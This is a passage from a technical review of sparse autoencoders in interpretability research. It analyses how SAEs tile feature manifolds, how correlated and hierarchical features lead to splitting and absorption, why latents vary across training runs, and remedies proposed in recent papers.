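The separability test of Engels and colleagues can detect some of them, whichever method produced the group. If "December" and "Christmas" are often present together but their strengths vary independently, the test will classify them as separable. Pairs of concepts whose values vary together are harder to detect. In European weather reports, the month and the temperature both follow the season, so their joint activations may trace a loop that no rotation can separate. Reports from Australia, where December is hot, would break this correlation.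 If the activations for those reports leave the loop, the loop came from the choice of texts, and the model can represent the month and the temperature separately.

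## How a sparse autoencoder represents a manifold

Grouping an SAE's latents into manifolds works only if the SAE divides each manifold among its latents in a way that fits the grouping method's assumptions. For a circle, a short calculation gives the division with the lowest training loss.

Take a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and n dictionary vectors of length 1 in its plane, evenly spaced at an angle δ = 2π/n. Suppose the SAE rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest vectors. A point at an angle φ beyond one vector then needs the coefficients sin(δ − φ)/sin δ and sin φ/sin δ. The sparsity penalty, known as L1, is λ times their sum,

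cos(φ − δ/2) / cos(δ/2),

which is 1 at a dictionary vector and largest halfway between two. Averaging over φ from 0 to δ gives

mean penalty = λ · 2 tan(δ/2)/δ.

| Latents on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Mean penalty, divided by λ | Cosine similarity of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 1.65 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 | 0 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 | 0.97 |

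The reconstruction is perfect in every row, so only the penalty differs. The penalty can't fall below λ, because unit vectors with coefficients that sum to less than 1 can't add up to a unit vector. For large n the excess over λ is about λπ²/(3n²), so doubling the number of latents removes three quarters of the excess. The penalty therefore favours local latents, but adding more of them soon makes little difference.

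Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with this penalty on points from a circle. The more latents an SAE had (4, 8 or 24), the shorter the arc each one responded to. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until the circle had dozens of them.

A TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents, has no such penalty. If two active latents are available for the circle, four latents in total reconstruct it perfectly, and adding more does not help. If only one is available, the mean squared error is 0.18 with four latents and 0.006 with 24. A low limit on active latents therefore also favours local latents, though for a different reason.

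### Capture, tiling and dilution

Suppose a manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent it:

- **Capture:** a fixed group of at most k latents rebuilds every point. The same latents are active all over the manifold, and their values change from point to point.
- **Tiling:** each latent is active on one patch, and the patches barely overlap. Moving along the manifold switches one latent off and the next one on.
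- **Dilution:** several latents are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The total is much larger than k because several latents cover each region.

They call the second arrangement "shattering" and use "tiling" for the second and third together. The number of latents needed for capture depends only on k, while the number needed for tiling grows with the size of the manifold. All three arrangements can reconstruct the activations well, so you can't tell from a low reconstruction error which one an SAE has learned.

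Formally, an SAE captures a manifold at precision ε if there is a group S of at most k latents such that

‖x − Σᵢ∈S zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε

for every point x on the manifold, leaving aside the SAE's constant offset. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions:

1. The dictionary contains k vectors that exactly span the manifold's flat subspace.
2. The largest overlap between any two dictionary vectors, measured by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, is below 1/(2k − 1).
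3. The SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is at most ε.

An idealised sparse decoder then captures the manifold with an error proportional to ε. It uses the trained dictionary but replaces the encoder with a search that repeatedly picks the vector best matching what is still unexplained. The proof uses earlier results on when such a search is guaranteed to find the right vectors.

The theorem's conditions are strict. The limit on overlap is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions, like the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It applies to the whole dictionary, so a single pair of latents that are too similar violates the limit, wherever they are. The theorem also assumes that training has produced a group of vectors spanning the right subspace, which is most of what we would want to establish.

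The gap between the ideal decoder and a trained encoder matters even for a circle. The search can return negative coefficients, so two perpendicular vectors are enough for it. The latents of an ordinary SAE are never negative, and two of them can reach only the points between their vectors. Covering a circle around the origin takes at least three, but among any three directions in a plane, some pair has an overlap of at least 1/2. A trained SAE therefore can't meet the theorem's conditions for such a circle. (A constant offset could bring the whole circle within reach of two latents, but both would then have to be active whenever the concept was absent.)

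### Known manifolds and Llama's

Bhalla and colleagues tested which arrangement training produces, using the same artificial data as for the Ising couplings, with four of the 48 known manifolds in each sample. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which 3 to 25 could be active at once. For each manifold, they picked the latents whose dictionary vectors best explained its true contribution, switched off all the others and measured the share of the contribution's variance that the remaining latents explained, called the restricted R². If the restricted R² is near 1 with only k latents, the SAE has captured the manifold.

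The score was highest with a budget of about four. With a smaller budget, latents were shared among several unrelated manifolds. With a larger one, increasingly many redundant latents were active at each point, which is dilution. A budget of four allows only one active latent for each manifold in the sample. The 48 manifolds span 2.6 dimensions each on average, so fixed groups covering four of them would need ten or eleven active latents. Although the SAEs came closest to capture at a budget of about four, that budget was too small to fully capture most of the shapes.

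The same researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Besides L1 and TopK, they used BatchTopK, which applies TopK's budget to a whole batch of activations; JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold; and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The manifolds came from short prompts about ages, temperatures, colours, years and similar concepts. As they allowed more latents, the restricted R² levelled off only well past the number of flat dimensions, and they conclude that these SAEs dilute manifolds.

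Individual latents were still selective. In the weekday plane, different latents dominated around different days. On the temperature manifold, Goodfire describes a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and one for extreme heat at the other. Most SAEs had latents that carried information about a year's decade and others that responded to its last digit, becoming active once every ten years.

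The latents for last digits probably respond to the token itself, because Llama's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a group of three digits and a single digit, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token. These latents don't cover patches of a smooth curve of dates. Some of the extra latents that the test counts as dilution may also represent other properties of the prompts. In the artificial data, the researchers knew each manifold's true contribution and could leave such properties out.

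Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a ten-million-latent crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents can span several layers. Ten latents responded to the number of characters so far in the line, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. For most counts, about two were active, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. The activations reconstructed from these ten latents alone closely followed the curve of 150 average activations, with slight kinks near the dictionary vectors, where the pair of active latents changes.

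Other ordered quantities don't divide as neatly. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models. For each quantity, they took the 20 latents that varied most with it and called a latent selective if its peak was more than three times its average. For bracket nesting depth in the smaller model, 15 of the 20 were selective, including one for depth 0 and one for the greatest depth. For number size, 12 were selective, but their responses rose and fell erratically, with no sign of an ordered family.

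The bracket result is weaker than it looks from the count. The average activations for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, and a probe that recovered depth almost perfectly on its training data was only 54 per cent accurate on new data. Bassi and Tomar suspect that the probe had learned which bracket characters tend to occur at which depth, and the latents may have done the same.

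### Competition for latents

The dictionary has a limited number of latents, so each one used to tile the months more finely can't represent a rarer feature. Michaud and colleagues ask when the finer tiling reduces the loss more than representing the rarer feature would.

They assume that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of inputs and its loss with nᵢ latents is Lᵢ(nᵢ), training amounts to minimising

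p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

subject to n₁ + n₂ + … = N, the size of the dictionary. A yes-or-no feature with a vector of length 1 has a loss of 1 without a latent and λ with one, and further latents change nothing. If every feature were like this, the SAE would learn the N most common ones.

A circle can use more latents. With λ = 0.1, going from 4 to 24 latents lowers the circle's loss by 0.1 × (1.273 − 1.006), or about 0.027. Each of those 20 latents could instead lower the loss of a new yes-or-no feature by 0.9. Dividing the circle more finely is therefore the better use of them only when the features still missing are at least about 670 times rarer than the circle. Differences of that size are common in language, so some tiling should be worthwhile even when it lowers the loss very little.

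For the general case, Michaud and colleagues adapt a model by Ari Brill of how neural networks divide their capacity. Let the frequency of the ith most common feature be proportional to i^−(1+α), and let the loss on every feature fall as n^−β. In the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the loss equally wherever it went. This gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β).

If β is larger than α, these numbers fall slowly with i, so most latents added to the dictionary go to new features and the number of features learned grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common features take up a fixed share of the dictionary however large it becomes, and the number of features learned grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary with ten times as many latents learns 5.4 times as many features.

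A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with a small β, and all the others were yes-or-no features. An SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, because it used nearly all the other latents on the manifold.

A circle is harmless by this standard, because the part of its loss that more latents can remove falls as n^−2. On a sphere with D intrinsic dimensions, n latents are roughly n^(−1/D) apart, and the removable loss falls as n^(−2/D). With α = 0.5, the bad regime then begins above four intrinsic dimensions. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of only about 0.05 for hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8, using the total loss. The total loss includes the part of the penalty that no number of latents can remove, so the removable part must fall faster than this β implies.

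### Whether real SAEs are in the bad regime

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because nobody knows α or β for a real model. They estimate α from how often latents are active. In two SAEs for Gemma 2, activation frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their formula the exponent is 1 + α, so these measurements would make α negative, outside the range their model covers. Latents are also a poor stand-in for features, since tiling turns one common feature into many rarer latents. Michaud and colleagues also estimate α from the exponents that describe how language models improve with size, which gives 0.07 or 0.34.

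The better evidence that SAEs may not tile real manifolds comes from the manifolds' shape. In the tests on circles and spheres, every point had the same length, but real features also vary in strength, which gives the circles of weekdays and months a cone-like shape. When the artificial points varied in length from 0.5 to 2, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension of the linear space containing the manifold, probably one for each direction along every axis.

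The encoder is a likely cause of this change. The penalty can't explain it, because the penalty scales with a point's length and so favours extra latents as before. Suppose a latent's input is the activation's component along the latent's direction, and its threshold is t. The latent is active when r cos θ > t, where r is the point's length and θ is its angle from that direction. With a threshold of 0.9, the latent is active within 26 degrees of its direction at length 1 and within 63 degrees at length 2, but never at length 0.5. Only a threshold of zero gives the same arc at every length, and that arc is half the circle. Four latents with zero thresholds, pointing both ways along the two axes, rebuild every point exactly.

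These experiments covered ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, and the argument doesn't extend to TopK, because a TopK encoder compares the latents with one another. Doubling the length of a point doubles all their readings, apart from any constant terms, so the same latents remain the largest. TopK SAEs can therefore divide a cone by angle. Bhalla and colleagues found that around the weekdays in Llama, TopK latents divided the space by angle, while L1 latents divided it along straight boundaries.

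If real SAEs packed many latents onto a few manifolds, many dictionary vectors would be very similar to another vector in the dictionary. On a circle, about 26 evenly spaced latents are enough for neighbours to reach a cosine similarity of 0.97. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were more alike than random vectors would be, but few were extremely close. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents exceeded 0.97. In one case examined, each of these latents had a neighbour that was never active in 250 million tokens, so the pairs weren't dividing a manifold between them. An SAE for the image classifier InceptionV1 had many more close pairs, but these could be duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage.

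The character counts in Haiku are also evidence against a runaway, in which larger dictionaries keep cutting the curve into finer pieces. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found latents with very similar ranges in each. The larger dictionaries did split some ranges by context, with separate latents for 20 to 45 characters depending on the width of the line. This is more like splitting a general feature into special cases than dividing the curve more finely.

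### Rotated tilings and random seeds

Rotating all the latents on an evenly filled circle by the same angle leaves every number in the table for the circle unchanged. The circle therefore has infinitely many equally good tilings, and only the random starting weights determine which one the SAE learns. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why training an SAE twice on the same activations can give noticeably different latents, a known weakness of SAEs.

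In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often SAE latents recur across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. A latent counted as recurring in another run if its cosine similarity with some latent in that run was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent.

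The unstable latents mattered less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable latents, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens.

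These latents didn't recur individually, but together they covered much the same directions in every run. The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE explained the unstable latents in a second SAE almost as well as those in the first. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that training often finds the right subspace, but that the axes it finds within that subspace are arbitrary, which is what the manifold account predicts.

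But the subspace is far too large to be one small manifold. Its effective dimension was 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable latents. Part of that gap may be because there were only about a fifth as many unstable latents. The subspace could be the sum of many small manifolds, but the measurement can't separate them.

Circles can't be the source of unstable latents. If two SAEs each place n evenly spaced latents on the same circle, every latent in one lies within half the spacing, δ/2, of a latent in the other. With four or more latents, that is at most 45 degrees, a cosine similarity of at least 0.707, so every latent counts as recurring however the two tilings are rotated relative to each other. Ripples in the curve make little difference. On a loop with ten equal harmonics and 24 latents, about as many as its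 20 dimensions require, the worst possible match still has a cosine similarity of 0.70. Unstable latents must therefore come from sets with more intrinsic dimensions, or from something other than tiling.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested their explanation on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Evenly spaced latents in the plane would always have recurred, so the SAEs must have learned a less regular arrangement, such as one that mixes in directions from outside the plane. The experiment shows that crowding features into a small subspace can make latents unstable, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show this is the cause in GPT-2.

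The share of unstable latents depended heavily on the type of SAE. At similar sparsity, 0.3 per cent of latents were unstable with an L1 penalty and 9.8 per cent with TopK, although the L1 SAE reconstructed less of the variance (83 per cent against 89). Both types are equally free to rotate a tiling, so if that freedom caused most of the instability, the L1 SAE should have had many unstable latents too.

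Bhalla and colleagues report a more direct comparison of different types of SAEs trained on Llama. The SAEs' dictionary vectors matched poorly, as did their latents' activity on ordinary text, but the latents' activity agreed closely on points from a single manifold. This fits the idea that SAEs represent the same manifold but divide it differently. However, any two SAEs that reconstruct the same points accurately must preserve most of the distances between those points, so some of this agreement was inevitable.

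There may also be fewer equally good ways to divide a real manifold than a perfect circle. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that different dictionaries divide the character counts in the same way because the curve has a definite beginning, at the start of the line, from which the ranges can build up. The ring of weekdays in Llama has no starting point, but its activations cluster at the seven days, so one latent per day is an obvious division. Rotating that division would put the latents in the empty gaps between days.

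### Steering with one latent

Researchers usually steer a model with an SAE by picking a latent and adding a multiple of its dictionary vector to the activation. When that latent covers one part of a curve, the resulting activation generally lies off the curve.

If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with one latent for each, adding the Thursday vector to a Monday activation gives a point of length 0.45 whose direction is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Adding twice the Thursday vector makes Thursday the nearest day, but the direction is still 22 degrees short. No finite amount reaches Thursday's direction, because the Monday component remains. Replacing one day with another therefore also requires switching off the original day's latent. Even then, gradually exchanging Monday for Thursday moves the activation close to the centre of the circle instead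 of through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Bhalla and colleagues propose that this is why steering with single latents often fails or has erratic effects, but the published tests move activations between average activations instead of adding one latent. Wurgaft and colleagues did this in their weekday experiments and in a test on a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. When they moved the network's activation in a straight line between the activations for two car positions, the frames showed a blurred or ambiguous car that then suddenly jumped to the end point. The car moved smoothly up the hill when they followed the curve of ordinary activations instead.

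The error from a straight step depends on how much the manifold bends over the length of the step. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature using two classes of artificial points on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. The advantage of a curved steering method over a straight one grew as the curvature increased. A single latent should therefore work reasonably well for small changes within its patch, such as making a warm day slightly warmer. Going from freezing to hot means moving through several patches, with a different set of latents active in each.

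## How correlation changes which features a dictionary recovers

A circle has no single correct set of latents, because rotating one good set gives another. If a network instead represents only discrete features, each with one feature vector, the correct dictionary is the list of those vectors. Whether an SAE finds it depends partly on which features occur together.

Describing an activation is easier when the correct dictionary is already known. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition. If every set of 2k dictionary vectors is linearly independent, an activation has at most one description that uses k or fewer of them. (Two such descriptions would differ by a combination of at most 2k vectors that adds up to zero.) This condition does not depend on correlation, but correlation matters when the SAE must also learn the vectors. If two features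 always occurred together in the same proportion, the activations would contain only their sum, and no method could separate them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that correlated or hierarchical features can still allow substantially different dictionaries in less extreme cases.

### What the recovery theorems assume

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an SAE can recover every feature exactly under four conditions:

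- the features are independent and have the same distribution
- each feature is almost never active
- no two feature vectors have a positive dot product
- the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features.

The best encoder then reads each feature along its own feature vector. If there are as many latents as features, this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The proof works because, as features become rarer, almost every nonzero activation contains only one of them. That feature's interference with the other readings is zero or negative, so the ReLU removes it. When several features are active, the same encoder can fail, as it did for the three vectors at 120 degrees.

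Correlated features violate the first condition. They often violate the third too, because networks can give related features similar vectors, as Prieto and colleagues found for words. The third condition is strict even without correlation, because at most 2m vectors can satisfy it in m dimensions. Cui and colleagues tested their theory on 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40, so the theorem doesn't cover their experiment. Even so, each latent responded to fewer features as the features became rarer.

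In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of analysis to related tools such as crosscoders. They replace the loss with a simpler one that counts only the inputs on which a single feature is active. They show that the resulting error is at most n²C(1 − S)², where n is the number of features, C is the largest reconstruction error, and each feature is active on at most a fraction 1 − S of inputs.

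The stated assumptions don't include independence, but the bound requires something close to it. Suppose two features of constant strength always occur together, on 1 per cent of inputs. Neither ever occurs alone, so the simplified loss is zero for every dictionary. But a dictionary that reconstructs nothing has a true loss of 0.01C, which is 25 times the supposed bound of 0.0004C. The simplified loss is therefore a poor approximation of the true loss when features are strongly correlated.

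Tang and colleagues also show that a perfect reconstruction doesn't prove that a dictionary has recovered the features. In one of their examples, the loss is almost zero even though the learned vectors are rotated away from all four feature vectors. Their basic loss has no sparsity penalty, so it doesn't favor the correct vectors.

### A condition for optimal dictionaries

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, with non-negative latent values. He makes no assumptions about how the features arise. To simplify the mathematics, he lets the encoder choose the best possible latent values for each activation, which a real SAE's encoder can't always do.

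In words, the condition is that while one latent is off, the others must still vary over a wide enough range. To state it exactly, write zⱼ for the value of latent j and divide it by its average over all inputs, uⱼ = zⱼ / E zⱼ. Let θ_dj be the angle between the dictionary vectors of latents d and j. Then for every latent d,

The point (1 − cos θ_d1, 1 − cos θ_d2, …) must lie in the convex hull of the points (u₁, u₂, …) from inputs where z_d = 0.

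The convex hull of some points is the set of all their weighted averages. Dorrell derives the condition by adding a small mixture of the other latents' values to latent d, then shifting the result to keep it nonnegative. If the condition fails, at least one such mixture lowers the loss, so the dictionary wasn't optimal.

For a single pair of latents, the condition reduces to

min uⱼ ≤ 1 − cos θ_dj ≤ max uⱼ,

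where the minimum and maximum are over inputs on which latent d is off. The lower limit matters only if the two latents are never off together. The upper limit is easy for most rare latents to meet, because 1 − cos θ is at most 2 and a rare latent's peak is many times its average.

Strong correlation alone doesn't violate the condition. For example, two features with perpendicular vectors of length 1 could occur together on 9 per cent of inputs and each occur alone on another 1 per cent, which gives a correlation of 0.89. If each feature has its own latent, the average value of each latent is 0.1. The condition requires only that each latent reach its average while the other is off, and here it reaches 1, ten times its average.

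Now let the features be "dog" and "labrador", again with perpendicular vectors. Every labrador is a dog, so the "labrador" latent is always zero when the "dog" latent is off. The condition then requires 1 − cos θ to be zero, so the two dictionary vectors would have to be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain these two latents, no matter how the network has arranged the feature vectors.

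The sparsity penalty can favour merging features that occur together. When the input is a labrador, the activation is the sum of the "dog" and "labrador" feature vectors. Separate latents for the two features reconstruct it with values that add up to 2, while one merged latent that points along the sum needs a value of √2, or about 1.41. The "dog" latent can then stay off for labradors and represent only the other dogs. If dogs appear on 10 per cent of inputs and labradors on 2 per cent, merging reduces the average L1 penalty from 0.12 to 0.108, with equally accurate reconstruction and no extra latents.

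Two latents can't achieve this saving for the correlated pair. If one latent pointed along the sum and the other along the first feature, representing an input with only the second feature would require a negative amount of the first. Inputs on which each feature occurs alone therefore keep the two latents aligned with the individual features.

The strength of this effect depends on how common those inputs are. Suppose "labrador" occurred without "dog" on 0.01 per cent of inputs, perhaps because the network sometimes missed the dog. The pair would easily meet Dorrell's condition. But the merged latent would still reduce the sparsity penalty by about 0.0117λ on average and add only about 0.00005 to the reconstruction error, so it would have the lower total loss for any λ above roughly 0.004. Dorrell acknowledges that the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

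### Splitting and absorption

This explains two odd patterns that researchers had already observed. In feature splitting, a small SAE has one latent for a broad topic, such as mathematics, and a larger SAE replaces it with latents for geometry, topology and so on. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but unexpectedly fails to activate on some inputs that fit it. In 2024, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described a latent that activates on words starting with S, but not on "short", which has its own latent.

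Dorrell treats both as ways of turning a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. If the dictionary has a latent for every breed, it doesn't need a general "dog" latent. If it has fewer latents, "labrador" gets its own and the "dog" latent comes to mean "any other dog". Mutually exclusive categories meet the condition easily. They meet it if their dictionary vectors are perpendicular and some inputs contain none of the categories. If at least half the inputs contain none, they meet it however the vectors are arranged.

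Absorption can mislead anyone who uses a latent as a detector. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that a general latent can be inactive even when the general information is present in the activation. For example, a search for texts about dogs that relied on the "dog" latent would miss those about labradors.

Tang and colleagues explain absorption differently. They prove that hierarchies create arrangements in which training can get stuck, because changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement. If this fully explained absorption, a better training method could eliminate it. In Dorrell's account, the absorbed dictionary has the lower loss, so better training would make absorption more likely. The dog example supports Dorrell's account for SAEs with an L1 penalty, since the losses it compares don't depend on how training proceeds.

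A hierarchy also affects features that have no latent. Suppose the SAE has one latent for all dogs and none for labradors. In the example above, the direction that best reconstructs both kinds of activation is the "dog" vector plus about 0.24 times the "labrador" vector (leaving aside the constant offset). Dorrell proves more generally that a latent must include part of a missing feature that is active only when the latent is. By contrast, an optimal dictionary can leave out a feature that varies widely while each latent is off.

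### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on a published SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on OpenWebText activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5 per cent of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs among them violated the condition, and neither did any of 77 million pairs when he included rarer latents. He also tested sets of up to 100 latents around the 25 that came closest to failing, and found no violations.

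The same SAE did violate the condition on text unlike its training data. Some pairs of latents failed it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but none did on English Wikipedia. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". In French it is active almost everywhere, so a latent for "as" and "like" becomes nested inside it, active only when the foreign-word latent is too. On English text, the foreign-word latent was nearly always inactive when these nested latents were active. In Python code, a latent for islands and beaches became nested inside one for stray spaces.

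Activations from other layers gave similar results. Layers 7 and 9 produced no violating pairs, but layer 6 produced 22 and layer 4 produced 146.

The violations show that the condition can fail in practice, so the clean result on OpenWebText wasn't guaranteed. But the condition is easy to satisfy, since a single token on which the narrower latent is active without the broader one can be enough, as in the labrador calculation. An SAE that has absorbed "labrador" also satisfies it, because absorption has removed the hierarchy. The result is evidence that the SAE is close to what its loss rewards, but it doesn't show that the latents match GPT-2's features.

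### When latents are plentiful

The dog example used only two latents. With more latents, even independent features can stop matching latents one-to-one. If two latents together reconstruct an activation, a third that points in the activation's direction can reconstruct it alone with a smaller L1 penalty, as the merged latent did for labradors. With unlimited latents, the loss is lowest when each activation has a single active latent.

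Activations in the same direction from the constant offset can share a latent, so the dictionary needs one latent for each distinct direction. As the penalty becomes small, the best offset approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Activations within λ/2 of the offset need no latent. In one of Dorrell's tests, the data formed a cross in two dimensions, and only four of 30 latents became active, one for each arm.

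For two yes-or-no features a and b with perpendicular vectors, a small penalty and both features off most of the time, the best dictionaries are:

| How the features occur | Two latents | Unlimited latents |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | a, b | a, b |
| Sometimes together, sometimes each alone | a, b | a, b, a + b |
| b only when a occurs | a, a + b | a, a + b |
| Always together | a + b | a + b |

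The second row covers both independent and strongly correlated features. At these extremes, the dictionary depends on which combinations of features occur, not how often. If the strengths of a and b vary separately, their combinations lie along infinitely many rays between the two vectors, and extra latents divide that range much as they tile a curve.

An SAE of realistic size has too few latents to represent every feature, so how often features occur affects which ones it learns. With λ = 0.1, a latent for a + b lowers the loss by about 0.06 on each input that contains both features. Under Michaud and colleagues' assumptions, a latent for a missing yes-or-no feature lowers the loss by 0.9 on each input that contains that feature. A latent for the combination is therefore worthwhile only if a and b occur together at least about 15 times as often as each missing feature.

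Correlation makes a dictionary much more likely to learn a latent for a pair of features. Two independent features that are each active on 1 per cent of inputs occur together on 0.01 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, they occur together on about 0.5 per cent, or 50 times as often. As dictionaries grow, they should therefore add latents for correlated pairs long before they add any for pairs that occur together only by chance.

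### When too few latents can be active

In TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, researchers choose L0, the average number of active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that setting L0 too low makes the SAE mix even weakly correlated features.

Their main test used 50 features with perpendicular vectors in 100 dimensions and randomly chosen correlations. On average, 11 features were active. They trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

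| L0 | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed several features |
| 11 | The SAE learned all the features correctly |
| 18 | Many latents were correct, but others mixed features |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true feature vectors had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, and here that comparison would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

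In a smaller experiment, five features were each active 40 per cent of the time, and one of them was positively correlated with the other four. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and lowered L0 from 2 to 1.8. The latents for the four features each gained a positive component of the fifth, or a negative component when the correlations were negative. The four features were uncorrelated with one another, and their latents didn't mix with one another.

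A rough calculation explains the signs. Suppose feature b is active on 10 per cent of all inputs but on 50 per cent of inputs that contain feature a, and no latent is ever available to represent b. The constant offset can supply b's overall average, 0.1. When a is active, b's average is 0.5, so the best contribution from a's dictionary vector is the remaining 0.4. If b never occurred with a, the best contribution would be −0.1, to cancel the offset. If a and b were uncorrelated, it would be zero.

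Negative components may be the more common problem in language, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could contain a meaningless negative component for "Harry Potter". Steering with such a latent would push an activation in a direction that represents no concept.

Raising an SAE's L0 during training doesn't fully undo the feature mixing caused by starting too low. SAEs whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many mixed latents, while those whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features.

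Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. One proposed guide is the average absolute similarity between dictionary vectors, since latents that mix the same features should resemble one another. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, small groups of latents also predicted labels best near that value, but many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

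The agreement with the labelling tasks makes it likely that many SAEs use too few active latents, but it is weaker evidence that 200 is the correct number. In one Gemma layer, similarity stayed low over a wide range of L0, and at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to improve while others got worse. The measure also treats similar dictionary vectors as a sign of mixing. If a network gives correlated features similar feature vectors, as the bag-of-words autoencoders did, the correct dictionary would contain similar vectors too.

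### Proposed remedies

Changing the encoder can help with overlapping dictionary vectors. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs implicitly rely on these vectors being nearly perpendicular, which makes them less able to extract correlated features. The encoder they propose instead unrolls matching pursuit, the kind of step-by-step search in Bhalla and colleagues' theorem.

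Suppose two dictionary vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and only the first feature is active, with value 1. Projecting the activation onto the two vectors gives 1 and 0.8, so the second feature appears to be active too. Matching pursuit picks the first vector, subtracts it, which leaves nothing, and stops. If both features are active with value 1, two steps of plain matching pursuit find the right latents but give them values of 1.8 and 0.36, and it needs more steps to correct these values. Costa and colleagues found that their SAE extracted correlated, hierarchical features from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Images of digits are far simpler than the activations of a language model, where the method would have to handle thousands of features.

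Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, aim for SAEs that give the same result each time. They call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and latent values. Their theorem excludes dictionary vectors that always occur together. They make three changes to a TopK SAE, adding one at a time: latents can take negative values, a penalty discourages overlap between vectors that are likely to be active together, and the encoder refines its answer over five steps. The table gives the overlap between the latents active in two runs, where 1 means that the same latents were active:

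| Activations | TopK | Negative values | Plus overlap penalty | Plus five-step encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random vectors | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Artificial, clustered vectors | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

The full method works very well on artificial data, but on real activations it produces SAEs that are slightly less consistent than the TopK baseline for language and much less consistent for images. It still reconstructed the real activations best, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem lies in training. The artificial data don't test whether the method recovers correlated features, because the researchers drew the feature values independently. Consistency also doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features, since one that absorbed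 "labrador" in every run would be perfectly consistent. A penalty on overlap could also push the dictionary away from feature vectors that really overlap.

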